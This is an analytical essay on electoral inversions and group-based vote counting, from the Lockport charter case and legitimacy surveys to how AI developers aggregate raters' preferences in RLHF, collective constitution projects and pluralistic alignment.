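In *Town of Lockport v. Citizens for Community Action* (1977), the Court upheld a New York law that let a minority of a county's voters block a new charter. The law required separate majorities among voters in the county's cities and voters outside them. In 1972 Niagara County voted on a charter that would have created a county executive and a comptroller.

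| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| City voters | 18,220 | 14,914 |
| Voters outside the cities | 10,665 | 11,594 |
| All voters | 28,885 | 26,508 |

The charter won by 2,377 votes across the county but lost by 929 outside the cities, so it failed. Another version failed in the same way in 1974. A lower court ruled that the charter should take effect because most voters in the county had approved it. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling.

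Justice Stewart, this time writing for the Court, distinguished a referendum on one question from the election of a legislature. Legislators decide many questions, so it is hard to say in advance which voters have a special interest in their decisions. A referendum can have different effects on groups that the law can identify. A new charter can shift services and powers between a county, its cities and its towns, and people outside the cities may depend on the county for services that city residents get from their city governments. The Court compared this to a merger of two towns, where it seems reasonable to ask each town separately.

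The comparison with town mergers supports separate votes when a charter moves powers from one group's local government to the county. It is less helpful when the charter creates a comptroller. Niagara's residents were deciding how to run a county they already shared, whereas towns considering a merger can still remain separate. The 10,665 people outside the cities who voted Yes also had the same local interests as their neighbours who voted No.

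Still, the Lockport ruling fits the case for milder blocks fairly well. Both groups had the same veto, the vote concerned the county's structure, and neither group could force a charter on the other. Gray, by contrast, concerned who would hold office, and in Reynolds a minority controlled the legislature on every subject. In Lockport the Court accepted a specific veto that had a reason behind it, but it had rejected a general minority veto in Reynolds, so the ruling does not make every block acceptable.

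### Whether voters accept inversions

A defender of an existing rule might say that these arguments matter less if people accept its results. In *The Effect of Electoral Inversions on Democratic Legitimacy*, Carey, Helmke and colleagues (2021) tested whether Americans accept such results. They ran two survey experiments before the 2020 presidential election, one with 3,395 people in March and one with 7,749 Democrats and Republicans in May.

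Each person read about one imaginary election result, in which a Democrat or a Republican won the Electoral College. In the first experiment, the winner led or trailed in the national vote by one or three percentage points. In the second, the winner led by one point or trailed by one, three or five. People answered three questions about whether the winner was the rightful one, whether the presidency would be legitimate and whether the victory was fair. Carey and colleagues averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 4.

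The average rating was about 3.3 when the winner had also won the national vote, but fell to 2.85 in the first experiment and 2.99 in the second when the winner had lost it. The share who called the victory fair dropped by 24 percentage points in the first experiment and 16 in the second, and the share who called the presidency legitimate dropped by 14 and 11 points, respectively.

People also gave higher ratings when their own party won. This effect was about as large as that of an inversion in the first experiment and somewhat smaller in the second. Surprisingly, people did not object more to an inversion when it helped the other party.

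Nearly all of the effect came from Democrats.

| Change in rating when the winner loses the national vote by one point | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | −0.87 | +0.05 (no clear effect) |
| Second experiment | −0.49 | −0.11 |

Democrats marked down a Democratic winner too, so their reaction wasn't just annoyance at losing. Carey and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect Democrats' experience of losing both recent inversions. The parties may also differ in how much they value equal votes, or in what their leaders tell them. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because researchers didn't randomly assign participants' parties or past experiences.

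The size of the national defeat made little difference. Only Democrats in the second experiment reacted measurably more to a five-point defeat than to a one-point one, and the extra drop was about 0.1. People who object to inversions seem to object mainly because the candidate with fewer votes won. This is closer to Wodak's view of the wrong than to the idea that the wrong grows with the number of people outvoted.

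These answers don't settle whether inversions are justified. If acceptance were enough, a presidential result would be justified in a country of Republicans but not in a country of Democrats with the same candidates, votes and rules. Acceptance can also depend on what people know. Democrats who knew more about politics reacted more than twice as strongly to a one-point inversion as those who knew less. When the researchers reminded Republicans that Trump had lost the national vote in 2016, their support for replacing the Electoral College fell. The reminder may have made them think about who benefits from the College, but it gave them no new argument for it.

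The mistake is possible in the other direction too. People rate a winner from the opposing party as less legitimate even when that candidate won both counts, but that doesn't mean the candidate shouldn't take office.

Acceptance still matters to anyone designing a constitution. Citizens who don't regard their government as rightful are less likely to obey laws they dislike, and a losing side that rejects the result may not hand over power. These are reasons to avoid inversions that people resent, even if there is a good argument for them, and to be careful about abolishing a rule that people accept.

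Colorado's voters consented to their unequal senate beforehand, and by a wide margin. That gave it a better claim to legitimacy than a rule people merely put up with, but the outvoted citizens could still ask why their votes should count for less. In Switzerland, it is difficult to tell how far voters consent. Most political parties and cantonal governments support the double majority, according to Swissinfo. But the cantons could keep it even if a popular majority opposed it, so its survival is weak evidence that most Swiss people want it.

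## Combining groups' preferences in AI systems

Companies that build language models also have to combine many people's preferences. In the usual method, raters see a question with two answers and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like any given answer. Further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that score well.

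*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method treats raters as interchangeable, which is the anonymity condition again. If two raters disagree, the method treats their disagreement as noise around a single shared standard. This makes sense for arithmetic, but raters from two countries may disagree about religious dress because they have different values.

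Fitting a reward model also involves a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues show that, with enough data, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random rater prefers an answer to another one drawn at random. The answer preferred by a majority of all raters wins if there are only two, but with three it can lose, even when nobody counts by groups. Suppose 60 raters prefer A to B and B to C, while 40 prefer B to C and C to A. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so it averages 60 percent. B gets only 40 percent against A but 100 percent against C, so it averages 70 percent and comes first.

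A small change in how the developer prepares the data can reverse this result. Many developers replace the votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model. A then wins both its comparisons and B wins only one, so A comes first.

Training can also turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in a model's answers. Suppose a model starts out giving A and B equally often, and 60 percent of raters prefer A. By the survey's formula, mild training makes the model give A 60 percent of the time, and training ten times as strong raises that to about 98 percent. The minority's answer almost disappears, much as the losing party's votes do in a state that gives all its electors to the winner.

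Some developers write principles for a model and train it to follow them. They can ask the public to help, but they still need a way to decide which principles to adopt when people disagree.

### Three groups and two answers

Suppose a developer asks three groups of 100 raters to choose between two answers to a question about what adults owe their parents.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | All raters |
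|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer A | 90 | 45 | 45 | 180 |
| Prefer B | 10 | 55 | 55 | 120 |

The developer could combine these votes in at least five ways.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All votes pooled | 180 | 120 | A |
| Majority in each group, then a majority of groups | 1 group | 2 groups | B |
| Average of the groups' shares | 60% | 40% | A |
| Support in the least satisfied group | 45% | 10% | A |
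| Majority required in every group | Fails in two | Fails in one | Neither |

B wins only under unit-first counting. A developer who cares most about the least satisfied group should choose A, because B would go against the preference of 90 percent of Group 1. A developer can therefore care about groups without using unit-first counting.

A rule that protects the least satisfied group can also go against the majority. If A had 80, 80 and 10 supporters in the three groups, it would win the pooled vote by 170 to 130 and win two of the three groups. But A's lowest support in any group would be 10 percent and B's would be 20 percent, so this rule would choose B.

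The last rule in the table leaves the developer without an answer. If a constitutional amendment fails, the old constitution stays in force, but a model still has to respond when a user asks the question. It could set out both views or decline to take a side, and whoever chooses this default decides what happens whenever the groups disagree.

### Who the raters are

Now suppose the developer finds only 20 raters from Group 1, perhaps because few people there read the language of the survey. If 18 of them prefer A, the pooled vote is 108 for A and 112 for B. B now wins, though nobody's opinion has changed, because Group 1 provides only one rater in 11. The option most raters prefer may therefore not be the one preferred by most of the people they are supposed to represent.

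If the three groups have equal populations, the developer can correct this by counting each rater from Group 1 five times. The 18 votes for A become 90, and A wins by 180 to 120 again. Averaging the groups' shares would have the same effect here, as it does with districts of equal size. But it would still give Group 1 a third of the total weight if that group's population were much smaller.

These two methods are easy to confuse because both can start with equal numbers of raters from each group. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) asked 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 language models. They collected similar numbers of comparisons from each of 22 groups, defined by country together with age, ethnicity or politics. They then weighted the results to match the census, so a large sample from a small group helped them measure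 its views more accurately without giving the group extra influence.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained a small model on international opinion surveys, treating each country as one group. One of their aggregation rules averages the countries' scores, which gives each country equal weight regardless of population. This equal weighting follows from a decision about how to organise the data, whereas constitutional lawyers argue at length about whether countries should have equal weight.

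Weights can't correct for people who had no chance to take part. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They matched samples of 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States to census figures, and sought similar numbers from each of the other world regions. But everyone had to speak English and work on the same online platform. In a country where few people speak English, those who do may have unusual views, and counting each of them five times would only amplify those views.

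For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. About a third lived in the United States, which has roughly 4 percent of the world's population. The majority view could therefore be quite different depending on whether participants are counted equally, countries are counted equally, or countries are weighted by population.

Kirk and colleagues also let panels drawn from their American sample pick a favourite model, then measured how well that model suited other people. All-male panels tended to choose worse for the whole sample than representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white people appeared to choose slightly better for the sample as a whole, but worse for people who were not white.

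### Who counts as a group

Dividing a group can change the result, as it did when a large unit's provinces counted separately. If Group 1 contains speakers of three languages, and most speakers of each prefer A, counting each language as its own group lets A win by three groups to two. A developer who sees the votes before defining the groups could therefore decide which option wins.

Raters, like voters, can belong to several groups at once. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, a 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat could take part as a member of three groups. The researchers used a statistical model to separate the effects of age, ethnicity and politics, and found that age mattered most. An AI model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral,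 came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over.

Counting these raters by ethnicity would therefore have missed their largest disagreement. But it would be strange to conclude that people over 55 are a constituent community. A label may predict people's preferences well without giving them any claim to be counted as a unit, and a nation may have that claim even when its members are deeply divided on the question.

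In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They showed them answers that reflected contrasting values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning, and found wide disagreement inside every country. A single answer for each country would therefore fail to reflect the preferences of many people who live there.

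### What the raters can choose

The same study found a problem that arises before anyone votes. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like it to offer comfort that draws on their faith, while others would prefer secular advice. If the raters see only secular answers, they cannot vote for a religious one, and no way of counting the votes will show how many people wanted it.

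Zhang and colleagues tested 21 language models and found that their English answers leaned heavily towards secular values and self-expression. When a model produced four answers to a question in the usual way, at least one answer reflected traditional values 15 percent of the time on average. When the researchers asked for four answers with diverse values, that figure rose to 60 percent.

They used the second method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. It includes subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, so developers can compare groups more fairly. Developers still have to decide how much weight to give each group.

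Even a good set of answers can't record everything raters want. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that people often attach conditions to their preferences. Someone may dislike a chatbot imitating a human by default but accept it if a user asks. A choice between two answers doesn't show whether a rater always objects to the behaviour or only when nobody has requested it.

### Requiring agreement across groups

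In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which develops ways for the public to influence AI, asked Americans to propose rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 adults wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The sample roughly matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but the organisers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. They removed duplicate and unsuitable statements, leaving 275.

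The organisers used software that sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, they multiplied the estimated share of one group that agreed by the estimated share of the other that agreed. They call the result "group-aware consensus". In effect, they accepted statements that scored at least 0.723, rather than every statement that most people supported.

The 0.723 threshold is much more demanding than a majority in each group. If 90 percent of one group and 75 percent of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.675 (0.90 × 0.75) and fails. If the first group has 700 members and the second has 300, the statement fails even though 855 of the 1,000 people support it. With equal support in both groups, a statement needs about 85 percent in each to pass.

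*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) misleadingly describes the project as "a kind of rule by the majority". Every accepted statement must have had at least 72.3 percent agreement in each group, but many rejected statements also had majorities in both. The median statement scored 0.70, which requires at least 70 percent agreement in each group, but that score was too low for acceptance.

In the example with three groups of 100, A would score 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.18, and B would score about 0.03. A would win if the developer had to pick the higher score, but both would fall far short of 0.723. A developer can therefore use the same formula to choose a winner or, by adding a threshold, as a veto.

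The rule's threshold makes it work much like a concurrent majority. However, when a principle is left out, the model follows its other principles and its earlier training, which the participants didn't choose. The accepted principles can also conflict. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve those conflicts, and say that choosing between principles will need much more human input.

The two groups also were not communities in the federalist sense. The software grouped people who voted alike, so a different list of statements might have produced different groups. One advantage of this method is that nobody has to decide which ethnic or national groups deserve protection. But a small community whose members disagree with each other would probably not show up as a group, even if it had a good claim to a say as a community.

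OpenAI combined people's views less formally. Each participant ranked four answers to each of a set of questions, and the company compared these rankings with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time. Where they differed, researchers and an AI model proposed changes to the rules. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the changes and rejected or postponed others.

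OpenAI says it focused on preferences "shared across the crowd", and it describes no weighting by country. It also acknowledges cultural divides in which no single default will satisfy everyone. Looking for shared preferences is a sensible start, but it gives no guidance on how to handle these divides. Because the company kept the final decision, the participants were closer to advisers than to voters.

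### Serving the least satisfied group

A developer who can't find an answer that every group supports might try to avoid serving any group too badly. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this by choosing among language models partly at random. They used votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models, and divided the votes into four groups by the language of the question.

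When all the votes were pooled, the mixture of models that would do best against any rival consisted only of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The mixture that would do best in whichever language group liked it least included four models from different companies. A user would get one of the four at random, with fixed probabilities.

For the three groups of 100, this method would give answer A eight times out of nine and B once. Against any fixed answer, this mixture would win at least 45.6 percent of comparisons in every group, counting a tie as half a win. Always giving A would guarantee 45 percent. The gain is small because Group 1 prefers A so strongly that even a few B answers greatly reduce the win rate in that group. Choosing at random also makes the system less predictable, which matters little for the tone of an answer but more for rules about what the system will refuse to do.

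Srewa and colleagues compared three simple rules, which rate an answer by the average, lowest or highest of the countries' scores. They also developed a rule that gives more weight to countries the model has served badly so far. They judge fairness partly by an index of how similar the countries' scores are. This index can be a poor guide. An answer that satisfied 45 percent of every group would get a perfect score, while answer A, which satisfies 90, 45 and 45 percent, would get a lower one, even though Group 1 would be much better off with answer A and the other groups would be no worse off.

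Sometimes the groups disagree less than they appear to, because raters had to pick a single favourite. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reports a small study in Malaysia in which 20 people judged whether answers to 107 questions were acceptable. For 79 percent of the questions, a majority accepted more than one answer. Only three people judged the answers to each question, so a majority could be just two. Still, the result suggests that some of the 55 people in Group 2 who prefer B might also accept A.

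A developer can also give different people different answers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for this, saying that any single combined preference suppresses minority views. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the data from Kirk and colleagues to test models tuned to individual users.

Adapting a model to each user works something like self-rule. If one user wants religious comfort and another wants secular advice, neither needs to outvote the other. But people still share a model's default behaviour and its limits on dangerous requests, so somebody has to set those for everyone. Halpern and colleagues add that adapting to each user may reinforce what that person already believes.

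### Looking for a real inversion

The projects differ in who took part and in how they combined the results.

| Source | People | Groups | Combining rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 US adults | Two clusters of similar voters | Product of agreement rates, with a threshold |
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | Region, age, gender and others | Pooled rankings, compared across groups |
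| OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | No group weights described | Shared preferences, then company review |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3,603 raters in five countries | Countries, with balanced subsets | Left to users of the data |
| Petrova and colleagues | 23,404 people in the US and Britain | 22 demographic groups | Pooled, with census weights |
| Khalaf and colleagues | Users of LMArena | Four language groups | Pooled, or best for the least satisfied group |
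| Srewa and colleagues | Respondents to international surveys | Countries | Average, lowest, highest or adjusted scores |

The Collective Intelligence Project has also collected views from thousands of people in more than 70 countries. Its *Global Dialogues Challenge* invited people to build on the results. The data are open to anyone, so each user can choose how much weight to give each country.

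None of the rules in the table takes a majority in each group and then counts the groups. A researcher could still count the votes that way and compare the result with the pooled winner. No documented case has turned up in these studies where an answer or a model won the pooled vote but lost in most groups. That doesn't show inversions never happen in AI training, since the researchers mostly set out to measure other things.

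The closest evidence is that model rankings vary between groups. Kirk and colleagues found that Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, while Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans. The choice of raters therefore affects the rankings, but a model can move several places without changing which model comes first. Petrova and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and among older people in both countries, so younger people's preference for another model was not an inversion.

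When people choose among many models, there may be no overall majority to override. Among the Americans in the PRISM data, the most popular model was a participant's first choice only 45 percent of the time, even though each person saw at most four models at once.

The best test would use two answers to the same question and enough raters from each group to measure its majority. The Community Alignment dataset comes closer than most, with 2,582 questions that each have at least ten raters. But ten raters spread evenly over five countries would be only two per country, too few to tell what most people in any of them prefer.

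## Which view should govern an AI system

The complaint about inversions starts from a common decision that binds a group of people, and the federal reply starts from communities with standing in a union. A company that trains an AI model has customers instead of citizens, and no nation has joined it, so only some premises of each argument apply.

### Whom a model's behaviour binds

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, distinguish two ways a model might subject its users to other people's values, through authority and through coercion. Someone with authority, such as a teacher, can give others a reason to act, while someone with coercive power can stop others from doing what they want. A chatbot that won't write an email in gender-sensitive language doesn't command anyone, so Steingrüber and Baum think coercion is the more pressing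 worry. Any coercion of the user would come from the people who wrote the chatbot's rules.

Whether this is coercion depends on the alternatives. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat. If its owner can easily use another assistant or go to the butcher herself, nobody has coerced her, any more than a vegan supermarket coerces its customers. But if this assistant is now the only practical way to shop, she has lost a real freedom.

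Switching to another company's model helps less when the available models behave alike. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared the advice of three models with survey data on local values. Japanese respondents were fairly individualist, but all three models treated Japan as more collectivist than the survey data showed. A Japanese user who objected would have gained little by switching.

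Switching also doesn't help people who aren't users. If a landlord asks a chatbot how to get rid of a tenant, the tenant didn't choose the chatbot and can't replace it. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) therefore start from everyone a system will affect, including small children and animals, who would need somebody else to speak for them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly describes the pluralist and democratic approach to alignment as a search for legitimate input from the populations that AI affects.

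So the first step of the equality argument is strong where a model's rule affects outsiders or where every available model follows the same rule, but weak where users can change the behaviour themselves.

### What raters contribute

Even where people have a claim to an equal say, the raters who compare a model's answers may not be exercising that claim for them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles a rater might have. She might extend the designers' judgement to cases they have no time to look at. She might supply evidence, for instance about what people like her find offensive. Or she might have authority, so that her choice itself gives the designers a reason to act.

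A rater resembles a voter only if she has authority. The paper argues that raters can have it, but also discusses some objections. The designers set up the process, and the raters answer to them. Raters are also usually asked which answer is more helpful or less harmful, which is a different question from how the model should behave.

Someone paid to compare answers for an afternoon probably has no complaint of her own if the company discards half her choices, but the people she was supposed to represent may have one if their preferences could influence the model only through her.

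Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a developer might give experienced raters more weight, or treat raters who influence one another as less than fully independent. They leave open whether democratic norms such as anonymity, which requires treating all voters alike, carry over to AI. If raters are more like witnesses than voters, weighting them unequally may be the best way to find out what everyone wants. For example, a developer might give more weight to answers from a group with too few raters. The claim to equal treatment belongs to the people the model affects, and a developer may need to weight raters unequally to meet it.

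### Nations that founded nothing

Developers often group raters by country because surveys record people's countries. Nobody in Chile or Israel authorised the raters from those countries to speak for the nation, and no country gave up any independence in exchange for a say in a chatbot's rules. The simplest argument for giving communities of unequal size equal weight is that they agreed to it when they formed a federation, and these countries made no such agreement.

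A people might still be an agent with a claim to be heard, but then somebody has to speak for it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026), OpenAI is reportedly working with G42, a technology conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates that would take account of the local dialect, culture and law. G42 can presumably tell OpenAI how Emiratis speak, but it is much less clear that it can say what they value. Most of the country's residents are foreign citizens, and the chatbot would affect them too. The government can speak with authority about the law, but its approval wouldn't show that residents accept its account of their culture.

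The premise that a community speaks through its majority is no easier to establish. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses countries as its cultural groups, and warns that national averages can hide internal minorities. For its evaluation, it defines a country's specific preferences as those that disagree with a reward model for the whole world. The paper calls this definition a convenience of measurement, not a record of authentic values. If nine tenths of Chileans' choices match the global model, the definition picks out only the remaining tenth, and treating that tenth as the Chilean view would make Chileans seem far more unusual than they are. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) adjusts for social differences between European populations before it compares countries.

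Asking a model what a nation thinks is risky too. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* uses a scale on which higher scores mean more individualist values. Nigeria scores 1.94, India 2.08 and Japan 4.07. The models' advice was too individualist for Nigeria by 1.85 points and for India by 0.82, but too collectivist for Japan by 0.43. The paper suggests that the models learned an old stereotype of Japan from their training text. If a developer used a model to decide how Japan would vote, the vote might reflect that stereotype rather than the views of Japanese people.

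The federal argument from members' interests survives better, because a group can suffer from constant defeat whether or not it ever founded anything.

### Persons and nations in a single count

Conitzer and colleagues describe how a developer who has to choose one answer for everybody could consult all the people it affects. The developer first trains a program to predict how someone would rate an answer from personal features, which could include age and country. The developer then runs the program on a representative sample of the affected population and combines the predicted ratings by an openly chosen rule. If each person's predicted rating gets equal weight, this method pools people equally and corrects for who happened to sign up as a rater. Conitzer and colleagues don't insist on equal weights, but their method shows what pooling would involve.

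The best argument for pooling is that it treats every affected person alike without needing a list of communities. A woman with a Turkish father and a German mother counts once, and nobody has to decide for which country. Pooling might also improve on what models do now. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) takes average human opinion as the ideal and measures how far a model departs from it. By this standard, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 matched opinion in the United States most appropriately, but it gave too little weight to opinion in most countries, especially developing ones such as Myanmar, Egypt and Libya.

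In a state, the number of eligible voters limits how many votes a region can cast. In AI training, a group's influence depends on how much data people collect from it, and losing repeatedly doesn't lead anyone to collect more. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) points out that the countries furthest from a model's default views generally have the least preference data and computing power to correct those views.

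Near-copies of an answer can work like extra votes. In the earlier example with three answers, B outscored A only because everyone ranked C below B, and C could just be a clumsier wording of B. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies are common, because the candidate answers come from a model that often expresses the same few ideas in different words. If those ideas are already popular in one country, people there can gain influence without supplying more raters.

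Equal samples don't guarantee a balanced result either. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) used data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. One of its models, trained on the same number of answers from each country, did not merge the countries' views even roughly in proportion. A persistent minority can also lose every time even when the data are perfectly accurate.

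Giving each nation an equal voice, for example by averaging countries' scores as Srewa and colleagues do, would take a lot of influence from Indians and do little for Libyans. The best argument for it is that a model used in a hundred countries otherwise carries, in the words of *Training-Free Cultural Alignment*, "the moral defaults of one population into all of them". But there are nearly 200 countries, so Libya would have about half a percent of the vote. That is several times its share of the world's people, yet Libyans would still lose whenever they stood alone. Meanwhile, one Icelander would count for more than 3,000 Indians.

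*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) suggests a better use for the idea. It tests how accurately models simulate the values of different countries, and scores them on both their average accuracy and how even their accuracy is across countries. A model could do equally well for Libya and India by giving a different answer for each, so serving countries equally doesn't require giving them an equal vote on a single answer. Equal service is hard to measure, though. The paper ranked models twice, first giving equal weight to 11 dimensions of value and then to 160 separate questions. The two rankings by average accuracy had a correlation of 0.933, but the two rankings by equality between countries had a correlation of only 0.567.

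### Letting the answers differ

Conitzer and colleagues compare the problem to a group of people who can't agree on a restaurant. The group can split up instead of making the minority eat somewhere it dislikes. Similarly, each country could build a system from its own citizens' feedback, or a developer could collect everyone's feedback first and then group people who agree.

A single model can also reflect different values, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this. A steerable model can answer from a given perspective, such as that of a culture or a school of philosophy. An "Overton" model, named after the Overton window, the range of opinion that people consider acceptable, sets out all the reasonable answers together. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would, so an answer that 60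 percent of that population favours appears 60 percent of the time.

None of these methods has to pick one winner, but each still requires a collective decision. A distributional model needs a target population, and Sorensen and colleagues ask who that would be for a general chatbot like ChatGPT. An Overton model needs a test of what is reasonable, which might be a minimum level of support in a poll. If an answer needs support from 5 percent of everyone, the unanimous view of a people who make up 1 percent of the world is excluded. If it needs support from 5 percent of any recognised group, that view is included, but so are fringe views from every group. The choice between counting persons and counting communities therefore remains, but it matters less because an answer only has to reach the minimum, not beat the others.

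With a steerable model, it matters who chooses the perspective. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can stereotype people. If a developer guesses from a user's location that she is Nigerian and adapts religious advice to match, she may get advice based on a religion she doesn't share. She avoids this if she chooses the perspective herself. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* adds that someone can be in the minority on formality, detail and style, so an averaged model suits her badly on all three. A model that follows the majority in her country could suit her just as badly.

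Conitzer and colleagues also see limits to giving groups separate AI systems. Doing so can divide people unnecessarily, and some institutions need a single system. The US federal government, for example, might want one that affects all its citizens. Separate systems may also conflict when they interact, and some answers affect people in other countries, whichever version of the model produced them.

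### Agreement and the choice of default

For rules that all groups must share, a developer could require agreement across groups, as Huang and colleagues did with their two clusters of American voters. The best argument for this is that no group has to accept a new rule that most of its members reject. Google DeepMind (2020) describes a similar idea in a summary of the philosopher Iason Gabriel's work, an "overlapping consensus" between the moral beliefs of people around the world. Human rights are the main candidate for this consensus, because they have wide international support and people have defended them from within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions.

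Steingrüber and Baum worry that people who disagree deeply may share only a "lowest common normative denominator", which would be too little to regulate a powerful system. Developers would then have to add rules that not everyone accepts, which would again impose values on some people.

The rule also needs a default for when there is no agreement. Suppose a developer asks five groups of 100 people whether a model should help private companies release reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet.

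| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model should refuse | 90 | 80 | 45 | 40 | 40 | 295 |
| The model should help | 10 | 20 | 55 | 60 | 60 | 205 |

When most people want the model to refuse but most groups want it to help, neither side has both majorities. If overriding the model's default requires both, the model will follow its default, whether that is to help or to refuse.

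A developer can fall back on what its previous model did, much as a state falls back on existing law. But that behaviour came from an earlier decision by the same company, and there may be no precedent for a new kind of request. Refusing isn't neutral either, since it favours everyone who wanted a refusal.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) considers what to do when people can't agree, and mentions minimal safety standards as one form a shared rule could take. Such standards seem a sensible fallback where a mistake would do serious, irreversible harm. They help less with questions like what adults owe their parents, where a model could describe the main views and let the user decide. That approach doesn't work for the company's request for practical help with the particles, because describing both sides wouldn't provide that help.

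### Principles that people could accept

Some philosophers would rather not settle values by vote. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than try to identify which moral beliefs are true. Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, presents an argument he developed with Geoff Keeling against two simpler aims: that AI should follow human intentions, and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. He thinks both give too little guidance when several parties are involved and lack the right kind of justification. For example, if the landlord's chatbot simply did what he intended, it would ignore the tenant's claims. Gabriel and Keeling want fair processes to produce principles that developers can justify to everyone affected.

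The best case for this position is that a majority, however it is counted, can be wrong about what it may do to a minority. If 60 percent of people, or 60 percent of nations, wanted a chatbot to insult a religious minority, that minority could reasonably reject the rule. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), a separate work on deriving principles from people's reasons, takes a similar test from John Rawls, that a constitution should be acceptable to everyone over whom it has authority. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also bases its common standards on fair agreement. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest that a version of such agreement centred on impartial deliberation could identify principles and guide an AI's moral reasoning efficiently.

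One way philosophers work out what people could accept is to ask what they would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will be. But this can't settle whether nations should have equal weight, for the same reason that the hypothetical federal contract couldn't.

Principles can also conflict, so somebody has to weigh them. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating the principles themselves as voters that rank a model's answers. This has the same weakness as counting by groups. Suppose honesty and kindness call for different reviews of a friend's bad novel. If a developer splits honesty into truthfulness and candour, honesty gets two votes and kindness gets one. Steingrüber and Baum mention another method, which weights each moral theory by its plausibility and picks the action with the highest weighted score. But people who disagree about morality will probably disagree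 about the weights as well.

The position also faces a problem about who has control. According to MINT Research's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that neither feedback from raters nor a written constitution gives a model political legitimacy on controversial questions. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques for putting values into a model, which either experts or the public could choose. That is true, but it leaves open who should choose. Daniel Bashir similarly objects that Gabriel largely leaves out who controls the fair procedures and who would implement their results. Steingrüber and Baum also point out that even a democratic procedure has to start from rules that some people may reject.

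Principles are therefore better suited to limiting what a vote can do than to replacing it. They can rule out insulting a minority, but developers probably can't use them to determine exactly how cautious a model should be about cooling the planet.

### A shared rule about cooling the planet

Particles released into the upper atmosphere spread around the world, and their effect on rainfall could differ from region to region. If the Chilean version of a model helps a company release these particles, a refusal by the Indian version does little to protect India. Most of the people affected don't use the model, and they can't avoid the effects by switching models.

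The equality view fits this case best. The rule affects everyone, so each person's interests should count equally in choosing it, including those of people who have never used a chatbot. The raters' countries never formed a federation, and giving each country one vote would give an Icelander far more influence than an Indian, even over India's weather. But counting people equally doesn't mean that a bare majority should be able to permit anything. Farmers in one region who could be ruined by a change in the monsoon have much more at stake than most people elsewhere, and they may always be too few to win a global vote.

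A reasonable rule would have an AI system refuse by default and require more than a pooled majority to change that. A region facing serious harm could block practical help for a release, but nothing else. Its people would have this power because of what they stand to lose, whether or not they formed a nation. Refusal is the better default here mainly because a company can ask again next year, while nobody can recover the particles after a release.

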